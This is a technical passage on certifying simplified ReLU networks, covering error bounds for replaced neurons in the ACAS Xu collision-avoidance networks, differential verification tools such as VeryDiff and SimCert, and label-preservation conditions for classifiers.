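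It is also unclear which advisory the test preserved. Lahav and Katz define the label as the output with the highest score, but in ACAS Xu the best advisory has the lowest score. They don't mention reversing the rule in their account of the experiment. If they did not reverse it, the test preserved the worst advisory instead of the best. MathWorks avoids this problem by multiplying the last layer by −1.

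To find a set of neurons that could be removed together, Lahav and Katz first tested each neuron separately, then used random inputs to narrow down the set, and then used Marabou to check the whole set at once. They report that this worked in 75% of the boxes and removed another 24.6% of the neurons in those boxes. That would average about 18.5% over all 50 boxes, but they report 12.3%, which is exactly half of 24.6% and would be the average if the strategy had worked in half of the boxes.

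According to the section on splitting, the experiments show very low error rates in most boxes. But the evaluation gives no output error for any box, and the steps used there did not include best lines. The experiments therefore don't test how well the error bound works on small boxes. The bound should be much better on them, since a neuron whose range has width w has a best-line error of at most w/8, and smaller boxes have narrower ranges.

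The introduction also gives a reduction of up to 71% in overall network size, with outputs that stay within a chosen tolerance of the original. This figure differs from both the 4.9% for the whole domain and the 82.5% average for the boxes, and is closest to the 70.2% average for stable neurons. One chart's caption gives ten sampled boxes while the text gives 50, so the 71% may come from an earlier, smaller run. It can only describe the copy for a single box, because all the copies together are much larger than the original network.

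### Boxes where the network becomes linear

In some boxes, Lahav and Katz removed every hidden neuron, which leaves five linear functions of the five inputs. In another box, they could remove only 58% of them. They don't report how many boxes became fully linear, or how many of those relied on the test that preserves only the advisory.

Shrinking the boxes usually can't make every neuron stable in every box, contrary to the paper's argument that sufficiently small boxes would make the whole network linear. A neuron switches along a boundary in the input space, and some boxes will contain a piece of that boundary however small they are, unless it happens to run along their edges. In the small network, the first neuron switches at x = −0.9, and repeated halving of the range from −1 to 1 never produces a cut at exactly that point, so one part always contains the switch. Full linearization therefore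 usually requires best lines in some boxes, with errors that shrink as the boxes do. For ACAS Xu, each further round of halving multiplies the number of boxes by 32, so a fourth round would create more than a million.

Replacing neurons separately in each box can also make the output jump at the border between two boxes. At x = 0.5 in the small network, the formula on the left gives 0 and the one on the right gives 0.18, both within their certified limits. Removing only stable neurons causes no jumps, because both simplified copies agree with the original network at the border. Jumps matter for a controller, since Julian and colleagues attribute part of their network's good performance to its continuous output, which smooths out artefacts of the table.

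### Storage and speed

Lahav and Katz recommend splitting for systems that have plenty of storage but need fast answers. They don't report the number of weights, the storage or the running time, but a rough estimate is possible.

Removing 82.5% of the neurons leaves about 52, or roughly nine per layer. A network of that shape without direct connections has about 550 weights and biases. Storing one such network for each box takes about 73 MB, or about 3.3 GB for all 45 original networks, which is more than the table they were meant to replace. Direct connections from folded always-on neurons could raise this to almost 11 GB. Even if every box became fully linear and needed only 30 numbers, the total would be about 177 MB, still above the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues consider sufficient. In their slides, Lahav and Katz list a compressed way to store the copies as future work.

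The simplified copies could still be much faster. The original network needs 13,000 multiplications. A copy with nine neurons per layer needs about 500 to 1,800, depending on the direct connections, and a fully linear copy needs 25. Finding the right box takes little time because the boxes form a regular grid.

### Networks with more inputs

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and halving the range of each pixel once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, a 237-digit number. Lahav and Katz did not test the method on image networks, and they say in their slides that they don't expect it to work well on them.

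Lahav and Katz suggest splitting the values of a hidden layer instead, but they did not try it. The system would run the first few layers as usual, then use the resulting values to choose a simplified version of the rest. This only helps if the layer is narrow. The hidden layers of ACAS Xu have 50 neurons, and halving the range of each one once would give about 10¹⁵ boxes.

### Later work

No one appears to have independently replicated the ACAS Xu results, but later research on provably safe reduction has pursued related goals. Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, shrink a network while they verify it and automatically tune the amount of reduction so that the proof still succeeds. For convolutional networks, they exploit the similarity of neighbouring pixels. They report that verification time falls by about as much as the number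 of neurons. Their goal is a faster proof about the original network, whereas Lahav and Katz want a smaller network to deploy. *Compressing neural networks via formal methods* is closer to Lahav and Katz's goal. Its pruning method uses lumpability, a condition under which states of a Markov chain can merge, and produces a network that behaves exactly like the original without retraining.

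## Why the bound is loose and what gives a tighter one

When the identity replaces the first ReLU in the small network and zero replaces the second, the layer-by-layer rule certifies a deviation in [−0.1, 0.7], while the true deviation stays in [0, 0.6]. A gap of 0.1 on each side matters little here, but in a deeper network the gaps multiply from layer to layer. This probably accounts for much of the 525.1 that Lahav and Katz report for the aircraft networks.

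Part of the gap comes from adding worst cases that never occur at the same input. The first neuron's error is nonzero only for x below −0.9, and the second neuron's only for x above 0.8. The rule adds the two worst cases, 0.1 and 0.2, which gives a bound of 0.3 on the fall in q₂, although q₂ never falls by more than 0.2.

The bound is also loose because the rule misses cancellation. The first neuron feeds both q₁ and q₂ with weight 1, and y subtracts q₂ from q₁, so the neuron's error cancels exactly in y while both ReLUs are on. The rule can't account for this because it bounds the errors in q₁ and q₂ separately, without keeping track of the fact that they come from the same neuron.

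In deeper networks, the bound is also loose because the rule passes on the whole incoming error even when a ReLU is off. Such a ReLU still outputs 0 if its pre-activation is slightly wrong.

### Errors that a kept ReLU blocks

This last cause is the easiest to deal with, because the range of the neuron shows how much error it can pass on. Suppose a neuron keeps its ReLU, its pre-activation z is at most u in the original network, and its pre-activation in the simplified network lies between z − A and z + B. The output can then fall by at most ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − A), which equals

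- 0 if z is negative,
- z if z lies between 0 and A,
- A if z is larger than A.

This amount never decreases as z grows, so it is largest at z = u. Similarly, the output can rise by at most ReLU(z + B) − ReLU(z), which is 0 for z below −B, z + B for z between −B and 0, and B for positive z. It is also largest at z = u. The refined limits are therefore

e⁻ = min(A, max(0, u)) and e⁺ = max(0, min(B, u + B)).

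| Range of z | Incoming error A, B | Plain rule e⁻, e⁺ | Refined e⁻, e⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−3, −0.5] | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0, 0 |
| [−3, −0.5] | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0, 0.2 |
| [−3, 0.05] | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.05, 0.4 |
| [0.1, 2] | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4 |

An always-off neuron still outputs 0 if the upward error in its input is smaller than the input's distance from 0. This rarely helps in practice, because Lahav and Katz replace always-off neurons with zero, which passes on no error. The ReLU limits error more usefully at switching neurons in late layers, where the incoming error may already be large. If u is 2 and A has grown to 100, the output can fall by only 2, because the original output was never above 2.

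The upward error of a switching neuron has no such cap, because nothing so far limits how large its output can become in the simplified network. Computing ranges for the simplified network as well gives that limit. If the neuron's pre-activation in the simplified network is at most ū, then e⁺ is at most min(B, max(0, ū)). The formula with u + B is the special case where u + B is the only known upper limit on that pre-activation. With both caps, the error at a kept neuron can't exceed the larger of its maximum outputs in the two networks.

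### Keeping the errors as symbols

Accounting for cancellation requires postponing the step that replaces an error with a lower and an upper limit, because those limits don't preserve the information about how errors cancel.

Let d₁ and d₂ be the errors in the outputs of the first two neurons, simplified minus original. The identity gives d₁ between −0.1 and 0, and zero gives d₂ between −0.2 and 0. Instead of inserting these numbers, carry the symbols forward:

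q̄₁ − q₁ = d₁ − 2d₂ and q̄₂ − q₂ = d₁ + d₂.

Both q₁ and q₂ are always on in the original network, so the identity can replace their ReLUs without any local error. Then

ȳ − y = (d₁ − 2d₂) − (d₁ + d₂) = −3d₂.

The first neuron's error no longer appears in the deviation. Since d₂ lies between −0.2 and 0, the deviation lies in [0, 0.6], which is its exact range. Replacing the third neuron with its best line adds an error d₃ between −0.25 and 0.25, so the deviation becomes −3d₂ − d₃. Its exact range is then [−0.25, 0.85], whereas the layer-by-layer rule gave [−0.35, 0.95].

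This calculation changes one step of the path sum that bounds the deviation. The layer-by-layer rule takes the absolute value of each path's product and then adds. Symbolic tracking adds the signed products first:

| Replaced neuron | Products along its paths | Sum of absolute values | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 and −1 | 2 | 0 |
| z₂ | −2 and −1 | 3 | −3 |
| z₃ | −1 | 1 | −1 |

In the aircraft networks, an error in the first hidden layer has 312.5 million paths to each output. If the products of the weights along these paths all had the same size and random signs, and every ReLU were on, their sum would typically be about 17,700 times smaller than the sum of their absolute values, because a sum of n random signs grows only like √n. This is only a rough guide to how much cancellation could matter, because trained weights aren't random and many ReLUs are off. The real factor could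 be very different.

The extra computation is modest. Each error requires its own column of numbers in every later layer. For an aircraft network with 13,000 weights and 300 hidden neurons, using a symbol for every hidden neuron takes at most 13,000 × 300 = 3.9 million multiplications.

However, symbols pass unchanged only through linear neurons. Suppose q₁ keeps its ReLU. In the simplified network, q̄₁ = x + 0.9, which falls to −0.1 at x = −1, and the ReLU raises it to 0. This correction, r, lies between 0 and 0.1. The deviation is now −3d₂ + r, so the certified interval is [0, 0.7].

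The remaining 0.1 comes from worst cases at different inputs, because r is nonzero only for x below −0.9 and d₂ only for x above 0.8. Splitting the domain at x = 0 removes it. On the left half d₂ is 0 and the deviation lies in [0, 0.1]. On the right half r is 0 and the deviation lies in [0, 0.6]. (Oddly, replacing the ReLU at q₁ makes the network more accurate at x = −1. With the identity the deviation there is 0, and with the ReLU it is 0.1, because the ReLU removes half of a cancelling pair.)

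### Differential verification

Over the whole domain, about 95% of the neurons in the aircraft networks keep their ReLUs, so a practical method also has to carry symbolic expressions through switching neurons. Researchers have developed such methods for comparing neural networks, under the name differential verification.

The alternative is to bound each network's output separately and subtract, which gives a loose bound. In the small network, with the identity at q₁ and q₂ and the third ReLU kept, y and ȳ both range over exactly [−1, 0]. Subtracting these ranges shows only that the deviation lies in [−1, 1], and the result would be the same for two identical networks with this output range, even though their deviation is 0. Differential verification instead bounds the difference between the two networks at every layer. The layer-by-layer rule is a simple version of this method that uses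 two plain numbers, A and B, for each neuron.

Paulsen and colleagues introduced the approach in 2020 with two tools, ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, which bound the difference with linear functions of the input. According to *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026), ReluDiff switches to constant bounds where a ReLU is nonlinear, while NeuroDiff bounds the difference between two ReLUs with linear functions, which is more precise.

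*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a newer tool that uses zonotopes. In a zonotope, each quantity is a constant plus a weighted sum of symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. For example, 0.25 − 0.5x + 0.25e has the range 0.25 ± (0.5 + 0.25), or [−0.5, 1]. If two quantities contain the same symbol, subtracting one from the other cancels what they share.

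A zonotope can't represent a switching ReLU exactly, so VeryDiff uses the best line plus or minus its local error:

ReLU(z) = az + ε + εe,

where e is a new symbol. Replacing the ReLU with its best line keeps the centre line of this approximation and drops the term εe. In the small network, the third neuron outputs 0.25 − 0.5x + 0.25e in the original and 0.25 − 0.5x after the replacement. The difference is −0.25e, so only the local error remains.

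Subtracting the two networks' zonotopes works less well for a ReLU that both networks keep, because each network has its own symbol for the approximation. If the third neuron keeps its ReLU, the difference is 0.25e′ − 0.25e, which ranges over [−0.5, 0.5], even though the neuron has the same output in both networks. VeryDiff avoids this by propagating a third zonotope, for the difference, alongside the other two. This third zonotope starts at 0 because both networks have the same input.

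In a weighted sum, let W and b be the original weights and biases, and W̄ and b̄ the simplified ones. Subtracting gives

z̄ − z = W̄(h̄ − h) + (W̄ − W)h + (b̄ − b).

Replacing a ReLU changes no weights, so the last two terms are 0 and this step loses nothing.

That is true only before folding. Folding deletes neurons and connects layers that were not connected before, so the two networks no longer match neuron by neuron. The user can avoid this problem by comparing the networks first and folding afterwards. The bound will still hold because folding doesn't change the output. For pruned networks, Li and colleagues restore the match by filling each gap with a neuron that outputs 0. Teuber and colleagues fill the gaps with rows of zeros and test VeryDiff on pruned networks, so Li and colleagues overstate the limits of earlier differential tools when they write that these can't handle pruned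 networks.

### Pairs of ReLUs, and a ReLU against a line

At a ReLU, the neuron can be always off, always on or switching in each network, which makes nine combinations. The table gives the difference between the outputs for each, with D = z̄ − z. (VeryDiff subtracts in the opposite order, so its signs are reversed.)

| Original neuron | Simplified neuron | Difference h̄ − h | New symbol? |
|---|---|---|---|
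| off | off | 0 | no |
| on | on | D | no |
| on | off | −z | no |
| off | on | z̄ | no |
| switching | off | −ReLU(z), from the original's zonotope | no |
| off | switching | ReLU(z̄), from the simplified network's zonotope | no |
| switching | on | D − ReLU(−z) | yes |
| on | switching | D + ReLU(−z̄) | yes |
| switching | switching | between 0 and D | yes |

The rows where the simplified neuron is off apply to a neuron replaced with zero, and the rows where it is on apply to one replaced with the identity. The identity case holds even if z̄ is sometimes negative, because those rows require only that the neuron outputs z̄.

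No row covers a sloped line, but the equation behind the layer-by-layer rule supplies one:

h̄ − h = (az̄ + b) − ReLU(z) = aD + [az + b − ReLU(z)].

For the best line, the bracket lies between −ε and ε, so the new row is aD + εe, where e is a new symbol. For any other line, let m and M be the lowest and highest values of the bracket over [l, u]. The row is then aD + (m + M)/2 + e(M − m)/2.

If D lies between −A and B, the row for the best line has the same range as the rule, from −(aA + ε) to aB + ε. It can still give a tighter bound in the following layers, because D keeps its symbols and they can cancel there. When the best line and the original network's zonotope use the same range, the new symbol is unnecessary, because that zonotope already has a symbol for this neuron's approximation error. The difference is then aD minus ε times that symbol.

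Unmodified VeryDiff could also handle a linear function az + b if the user rewrites it as a ReLU that is always active. To do this, the user adds a constant large enough to keep the sum positive, then corrects the biases of the next layer. But this changes the weights, so the calculation brings in the separate zonotopes of the two networks, and the bound can be looser than with the new row.

The bound in the last row of the table can be looser than the one from the layer-by-layer rule. The difference between two ReLUs always lies between 0 and D, and VeryDiff encloses this region between two parallel lines. If D ranges from −0.1 to 0.4, the enclosure has the range [−0.4, 0.4], whereas the layer-by-layer rule gives [−0.1, 0.4]. Neither method is always better, so a program can compute both and keep the tighter limit in each direction, as with Fast-Lin and interval arithmetic.

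The difference zonotope also contains the inputs, so it gives a limit for each input as well as one for the whole domain. In *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction*, Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022) build a simplified network that outputs an interval containing the original output for any input. The interval's width varies with the input, and the interval shrinks to the exact value at one input that the user chooses. They report intervals several orders of magnitude tighter than those of earlier methods that hold for every input. This could suit a controller that mostly operates near one known state, if the surrounding system can use an interval instead of a single number.

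### What VeryDiff achieves

Teuber and colleagues tested whether VeryDiff could prove that two networks' outputs differ by less than a given amount. The second network in each pair was a pruned version of the first, sometimes trained further. The ACAS networks are the aircraft networks, and the MNIST queries cover small changes to images of digits. The other tools are the general-purpose verifiers α,β-CROWN and Marabou, and NeuroDiff, NNEquiv and MILPEquiv, which compare networks.

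| Benchmark | Other tool | Proofs by the other tool | Proofs by VeryDiff | VeryDiff's median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 15.4 |
| ACAS | Marabou | 110 | 150 | 141.3 |
| ACAS | NNEquiv | 37 | 150 | 37.3 |
| ACAS | MILPEquiv | 16 | 150 | 7,224.8 |
| ACAS | NeuroDiff | 121 | 169 | 43.1 |
| MNIST | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 352 | 516.9 |
| MNIST | Marabou | 10 | 352 | 183.9 |
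| MNIST | NNEquiv | 0 | 352 | 12.6 |
| MNIST | NeuroDiff | 410 | 457 | 4.5 |

VeryDiff's totals against NeuroDiff are different because NeuroDiff checks a slightly different property, so Teuber and colleagues ran that comparison separately. The speed-ups cover only queries that both tools solved. Teuber and colleagues warn that the figure of 516.9 may be exaggerated, since α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time on the MNIST queries refining the bounds of single neurons. (The speed-up of more than 300 times in their abstract is for a property of labels, not for numerical deviations.)

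On the MNIST networks, the difference zonotope let VeryDiff prove about 15 times as many queries as the same program without it. VeryDiff is weaker at finding inputs where two networks differ too much. On MNIST it found 62, while α,β-CROWN found 110.

None of these pairs came from replacing ReLUs with lines, so the figures don't carry over directly. Teuber and colleagues note that larger differences between the weights can reduce the advantage, so the method of Lahav and Katz, where the weights are identical, should be a favourable case in that respect. They also name the accumulation of ReLU approximations as a limit, which would affect the aircraft networks because they have six hidden layers.

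When its bound is too loose, VeryDiff halves the input box and tries again on each half. But a proof may need a great many boxes, and Teuber and colleagues don't guarantee that the process will end with an answer.

### The cost of an exact answer

No known algorithm quickly finds the exact largest deviation for every pair of networks. Teuber and colleagues report from earlier work that deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within a given distance of each other is coNP-complete. If the networks differ by too much somewhere, a list of which neurons are on and off in each network is a short proof, because both networks are linear for that pattern and a linear program can quickly find an input where they differ by too much. If they never differ by too much, no one knows a kind of proof that is always short, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

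The problem is hard even when the two networks differ in only one replaced neuron. Suppose we add a ReLU after the output of any single-output network g, then replace that ReLU with zero. The deviation is −ReLU(g(x)), which stays within a positive limit δ exactly when g(x) ≤ δ for every input. Checking this is the ordinary verification problem for g, which is also coNP-complete.

Exact methods can still work on small networks. *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combines the original and simplified networks into one. Each layer of the combined network holds the corresponding layers of both networks side by side, with no connections between them, and a final layer subtracts one output from the other. Any verifier for single networks can then bound the deviation.

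If one of the networks has fewer layers, Mo and colleagues add layers that copy their input. In a folded network, linear neurons can output negative values, which a copying layer with a ReLU would turn into 0. Two neurons can carry such a value v as ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v), which is how Manino and colleagues handle negative inputs. Using the unfolded network also avoids the problem.

Mo and colleagues compute the set of possible deviations by splitting it wherever a ReLU switches, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially. If the largest deviation exceeds the target, they retrain the compressed network and repeat the calculation.

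A mixed-integer solver can also search the combined network, and for a simplified network the problem is smaller than it first appears:

- The layers before the first replaced neuron are identical in both networks, so they need only one copy. Lahav and Katz do the same in their query for forward-redundant neurons, where the second copy starts at the replaced neuron.
- A neuron whose ReLU a linear function has replaced needs no switch variable in the simplified copy. If splitting the domain has made the simplified copy fully linear, only the original's switching neurons need one.
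- The limits from the layer-by-layer rule can serve as extra constraints, −A ≤ z̄ − z ≤ B, which stop the solver from treating the two copies as unrelated while it relaxes the switches.

The solver minimises and maximises ȳ − y for each output, which takes ten queries for an aircraft network. Running them would be a sensible last step after choosing the replacements, even if the faster rule guided the choice.

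### Certifying most inputs instead of all

Another way to get a tighter bound is to accept a weaker guarantee. SimCert certifies that the deviation stays within a tolerance for a given share of the inputs, such as 99.99%. Li and colleagues argue that a worst-case proof fails if any input exceeds the tolerance, however rare such inputs are.

The method begins like NeuroDiff and finds two linear functions of the input that enclose the deviation. Li and colleagues then treat the input as random, with every coordinate independent of the others. A linear function of many independent inputs is usually close to its average, and Bernstein's inequality limits how often it strays. If Z has variance σ² and never lies more than M from its average, the probability that it exceeds the average by t or more is at most

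exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

An earlier method, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of the inputs but not on the variance. Compression errors tend to vary little, so Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, often gives a tighter bound.

Neither inequality is tight when there are few inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues' paper, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and the deviation lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the deviation stays within 0.5 for at least 13.9% of values of x, and Bernstein's guarantees 23.6%. A direct calculation guarantees 77.8%, because the upper function never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one is below −0.5 only when x is below about −0.556. For an aircraft network with five inputs, a more exact calculation of this kind may be worth the effort.

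Li and colleagues also measured how much larger an input change the weaker guarantee allows. They pruned an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons and changed 30 randomly chosen pixels of an image. The table gives the largest change for which they could certify the tolerance with each tool. NeuroDiff certifies it for all inputs, and SimCert for 99.99% of them.

| Neurons pruned | Tolerance | Certified change, all inputs | Certified change, 99.99% of inputs | Gain |
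|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.500 | 8.7% |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.372 | 20.0% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.350 | 16.8% |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.439 | 19.3% |

These gains are modest considering that the user gives up any limit on the deviation for the remaining 0.01% of inputs. If a controller ran its network once a second on inputs spread evenly over the domain, it would receive one of these inputs about every 2.8 hours on average. Real inputs are not spread evenly, and they are rarely independent. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and an aircraft that enters a bad region of the domain may stay there for many seconds.

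The paper's formulas for carrying the limits through a layer also contain an error. They multiply lower limits by the weights to get new lower limits, even when the weights are negative. If h lies between 0 and 1, then −2h lies between −2 and 0, but the printed formula gives a lower limit of 0. The correct formula swaps the lower and upper limits for negative weights, as the layer-by-layer rule does. If the program follows the printed formulas, its certificates may be invalid, and the figures in the table need checking.

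With the correct formulas, the two linear functions also have a maximum and a minimum over the domain. A certificate could therefore give two limits without extra computation, a small one that holds for 99.99% of inputs and a larger one that holds for all inputs.

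## When the label has to stay the same

A classifier computes one score per label and returns the label with the highest score. Someone who uses only the label may not mind if the scores change, as long as the label stays the same. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) treats a limit on how far the outputs deviate as suitable for networks whose numerical output matters, and label agreement as a more relaxed requirement for classifiers. However, neither requirement implies the other.

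### How large a lead is enough

Suppose label k wins at some input in the original network. Its lead over another label j is yₖ − yⱼ. The layer-by-layer rule gives each output a lower error A and an upper error B, so in the simplified network

ȳₖ ≥ yₖ − Aₖ and ȳⱼ ≤ yⱼ + Bⱼ.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

ȳₖ − ȳⱼ ≥ (yₖ − yⱼ) − (Aₖ + Bⱼ).

Label k therefore still wins if its lead over every other label j is greater than Aₖ + Bⱼ. (In the aircraft networks the lowest score wins, so the condition uses k's upper error and j's lower error instead.)

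The argument also works in reverse. If the simplified network's winning label k leads every other label j by more than Bₖ + Aⱼ, the original network must give the same label. A system could accept the simplified network's answer in those cases and run the original network otherwise.

The lead condition can be much too strict, because it allows for the two scores erring in opposite directions even when a replacement always moves them together. Suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer feeds every output with weight 100, and replacing it with zero gives a local error of 1. All the scores fall by the same amount, up to 100, so no label changes, but the condition still requires a lead of more than 100. The user can avoid this by adding an output neuron that computes yₖ − yⱼ and bounding its deviation directly. The replaced neuron feeds this new output with weight 100 − 100 = 0, so the certified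 change in the lead is 0. This bound is never looser than Aₖ + Bⱼ, and a classifier with five labels needs only ten such differences.

### A small error can change more labels than a large one

Lahav and Katz give an example with one input between −1 and 1 and two labels. Label 1 wins for inputs above 0.1 and label 2 for inputs below it. One of the ReLUs is on only for inputs above 0.2, where it increases label 1's lead. At the input 0.5, the scores are 1.3 and 0.3. If zero replaces that ReLU, they become 1.0 and 0.6, so label 1 still wins. The following formulas reproduce all of these numbers:

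y₁ = x + 0.5 + h and y₂ = 0.6 − h, with h = ReLU(x − 0.2).

If the best line replaces the ReLU instead, that line is 0.4x + 0.16 in terms of the input x, because the pre-activation x − 0.2 ranges over [−1.2, 0.8].

| Replacement for h | Local error | Label 1's lead | Inputs whose label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | x − 0.1 + 2h | none |
| Zero | 0.8 | x − 0.1 | none |
| Best line | 0.24 | 1.8x + 0.22 | from about −0.12 to 0.1 |

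The best line has less than a third of the zero function's local error, but it changes the label for about 11% of the domain. The two scores are equal at x = 0.1, so any error in the lead there moves the boundary between the labels. The zero function is exact there because the ReLU is off. The best line outputs 0.2 there, which gives label 1 a lead of 0.4.

A smaller error would still move the boundary, but by less. Scores vary continuously with the input, so if two labels both win somewhere in a box, the top two scores are equal at some input in between. Close enough to that input, the lead is smaller than any given positive error limit, so no such limit can guarantee that every label in the box stays the same. Lahav and Katz consider it reasonable to assume that neurons with a small local error also preserve the label, but that assumption is safe only away from the boundaries.

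For the zero replacement, the lead condition certifies only some of the inputs that keep their label. The neuron's output can be too low by 0.8 and is never too high, so A₁ = 0.8, B₁ = 0, A₂ = 0 and B₂ = 0.8. Label 2 needs a lead of more than A₂ + B₁ = 0, which it has for every input below 0.1. Label 1 needs a lead of more than A₁ + B₂ = 1.6, which it has only for inputs above 0.7. Inputs between 0.1 and 0.7 also keep their label, but the condition doesn't prove it. With a single limit of 0.8 in both directions, label 2 would also need a lead of more than 1.6. Its lead never exceeds 1.1, so the condition would certify none of its inputs.

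### Testing for exact agreement

Lahav and Katz have two tests that look for an actual difference between the networks instead of adding up errors. The test for forward redundancy asks whether the effect of a replacement disappears within some number of layers. In their example, a ReLU outputs 1 when the network's input is 1, and the network outputs 12. Setting the ReLU to 0 changes the next weighted sums and their ReLUs, but the output stays at 12, and it is also unchanged for every other input. Here is another network with the same values at x = 1, where x again lies between −1 and 1:

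h = ReLU(x) and g = ReLU(x + 2)

p = ReLU(g + h) and q = ReLU(h)

y = 4p − 4q

Since g and h are never negative, p = g + h and q = h, so y = 4g. At x = 1, p is 4 and q is 1. Replacing h with zero changes them to 3 and 0, but y is 12 in both networks. The layer-by-layer rule would certify only that the deviation lies in [−4, 4]. Symbolic errors would show that it is 0, because both second-layer ReLUs stay on in both networks. Symbolic errors can fail when a later ReLU blocks the change instead of a subtraction cancelling it, and then the test needs a verification query.

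Lahav and Katz treat weighted sums and ReLUs as separate layers and call their example 2-forward-redundant because two layers change. By their formal definition, which counts up to a layer that agrees, it would be 3-forward-redundant. They also note that once one layer agrees, all later layers agree. That holds only if no connection skips the layer, and folding creates such connections. Their procedure avoids this problem by comparing the outputs themselves.

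For classifiers, Lahav and Katz use a weaker test. A neuron is result-preserving redundant if replacing it leaves the winning label unchanged for every input, even if the scores change. The ReLU in the two-label example meets this condition, as does any neuron whose replacement leaves all the outputs unchanged. A classifier therefore doesn't need a separate test for forward redundancy.

If each simplified network always gives the same label as the one before it, the last one always gives the same label as the original. Testing each replacement separately against the original doesn't guarantee this, because two replacements that each preserve the label alone can change it together. For example, if a label leads by 1 and each of two replacements lowers its lead by 0.6, either one alone leaves a lead of 0.4, but both together leave −0.2 and change the label.

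### The query with two copies

Both tests give a verification engine a network in which everything from the replaced neuron onward appears twice, once with the ReLU and once with the replacement function. The engine searches the domain for an input that makes the copies differ, either in the chosen layer or in the winning label. The user can replace the neuron if the engine proves that no such input exists, but keeps the ReLU if the engine runs out of time.

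The labels differ if some label k has the highest score in the original copy but another label j scores higher than k in the modified copy. Five labels give 20 combinations of k and j. The comparison in the modified copy must be strict (ȳⱼ > ȳₖ). At x = 0.1 in the two-label example, the two labels tie in both copies, so a query that accepted ȳⱼ ≥ ȳₖ would wrongly report a difference.

The second copy makes the search harder. In an aircraft network, testing a neuron in the first hidden layer requires duplicating the other five hidden layers, which raises the number of ReLUs from 300 to 550. Testing a neuron in the last hidden layer adds no ReLUs because there are no later hidden layers to duplicate.

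### Why bounding the difference doesn't help

Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks always give the same label is coNP-complete, like deciding whether their deviation stays within a limit. To show that this problem is at least as hard as ordinary verification, they turn any set of constraints on a network's inputs and outputs into a pair of classifiers. The first always returns label 1. The second gives label 1 the score d and label 2 the score −d, where d is negative exactly when an input satisfies all the constraints. The second classifier returns label 2 only for those inputs, so finding a disagreement is the same as finding an input that satisfies the constraints.

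As with deviations, replacing one neuron is enough to make the problem this hard. For example, label 1 could have the score ReLU(g(x)) for some network g, and label 2 a constant positive score c. Replacing that ReLU with zero then preserves every label only if g(x) never exceeds c.

VeryDiff's difference zonotope, so useful for numerical deviations, made the results for labels slightly worse:

| MNIST networks | Proofs without the difference zonotope | Proofs with it | Disagreements found without it | Disagreements found with it |
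|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned | 895 | 885 | 74 | 53 |
| Pruned and trained further | 1,433 | 1,401 | 152 | 131 |

The label test assumes only that label k wins in the first network, so k's lead over another label j is at least 0 there. If the difference zonotope shows that the second network lowers this lead by at most c, then the lead in the second network is at least −c, which proves nothing unless c is 0. The proof therefore has to come from the separate bounds on the two networks, and computing the difference takes time that VeryDiff could spend on splitting the domain more finely. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits every kind of differential verification, not only methods that use zonotopes.

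In the two-label example, separate bounds are enough to show that the label stays the same. For inputs from 0.2 to 1, label 1 leads by at least 0.1 in both networks. For inputs below 0.2, the replaced ReLU outputs zero, so both networks give the same output.

### Agreement where the original is confident

Bounding the difference becomes useful if the original's lead has to be larger than 0. Lahav and Katz suggest ignoring inputs whose two best scores are nearly equal. Teuber and colleagues define the exception through the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

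softmaxₖ = e^(yₖ) / Σ e^(yᵢ), where the sum includes every label i.

They call the largest of these numbers the network's confidence, and require agreement only where the original's confidence is at least δ, for some δ of at least 0.5. If label k has that confidence, moving its own term to the left side gives

(1 − δ)·e^(yₖ) ≥ δ·Σ e^(yⱼ), where the sum includes every label except k.

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Hence (1 − δ)·e^(yₖ) ≥ δ·e^(yⱼ) for every other label j, and taking logarithms gives

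yₖ − yⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

If simplifying the network changes each output by at most E, the label stays the same whenever the original network's top output leads every other output by more than 2E. The lead is always that large when the original network's softmax confidence is above 1/(1 + e^(−2E)).

| Largest error on each output | Lead needed | Confidence above which every label survives |
|---|---|---|
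| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 |

The same error bounds also limit how far the confidence can fall, because an error of at most E on each output divides the odds of the winning label by at most e^(2E). Lahav and Katz mention a drop from 80% to 60% as an example of an acceptable loss. That drop lowers the odds from 4 to 1.5, so an error of up to 0.49 on each output can't cause a larger one.

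The required lead is equivalent to confidence δ only when there are two labels. With more labels, some inputs with confidence below δ also have that lead. For example, at δ = 0.9 the lead is about 2.2, but if four other labels all trail by exactly that much, the confidence is only about 0.69. A proof based on the lead is still valid, but it has to cover these extra inputs and can fail because of them.

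Teuber and colleagues tried this on 40 pruned and retrained versions of small networks that classify particle jets, a task from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They ran 1,600 queries with different input ranges and values of δ from 0.5 to 0.9999999. In 1,427 of them, VeryDiff found an input where the original was confident enough and the pruned network gave a different label. This is partly because pruning had reduced some networks' accuracy from about 75% to below 50%. VeryDiff proved agreement in 77 queries, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN.

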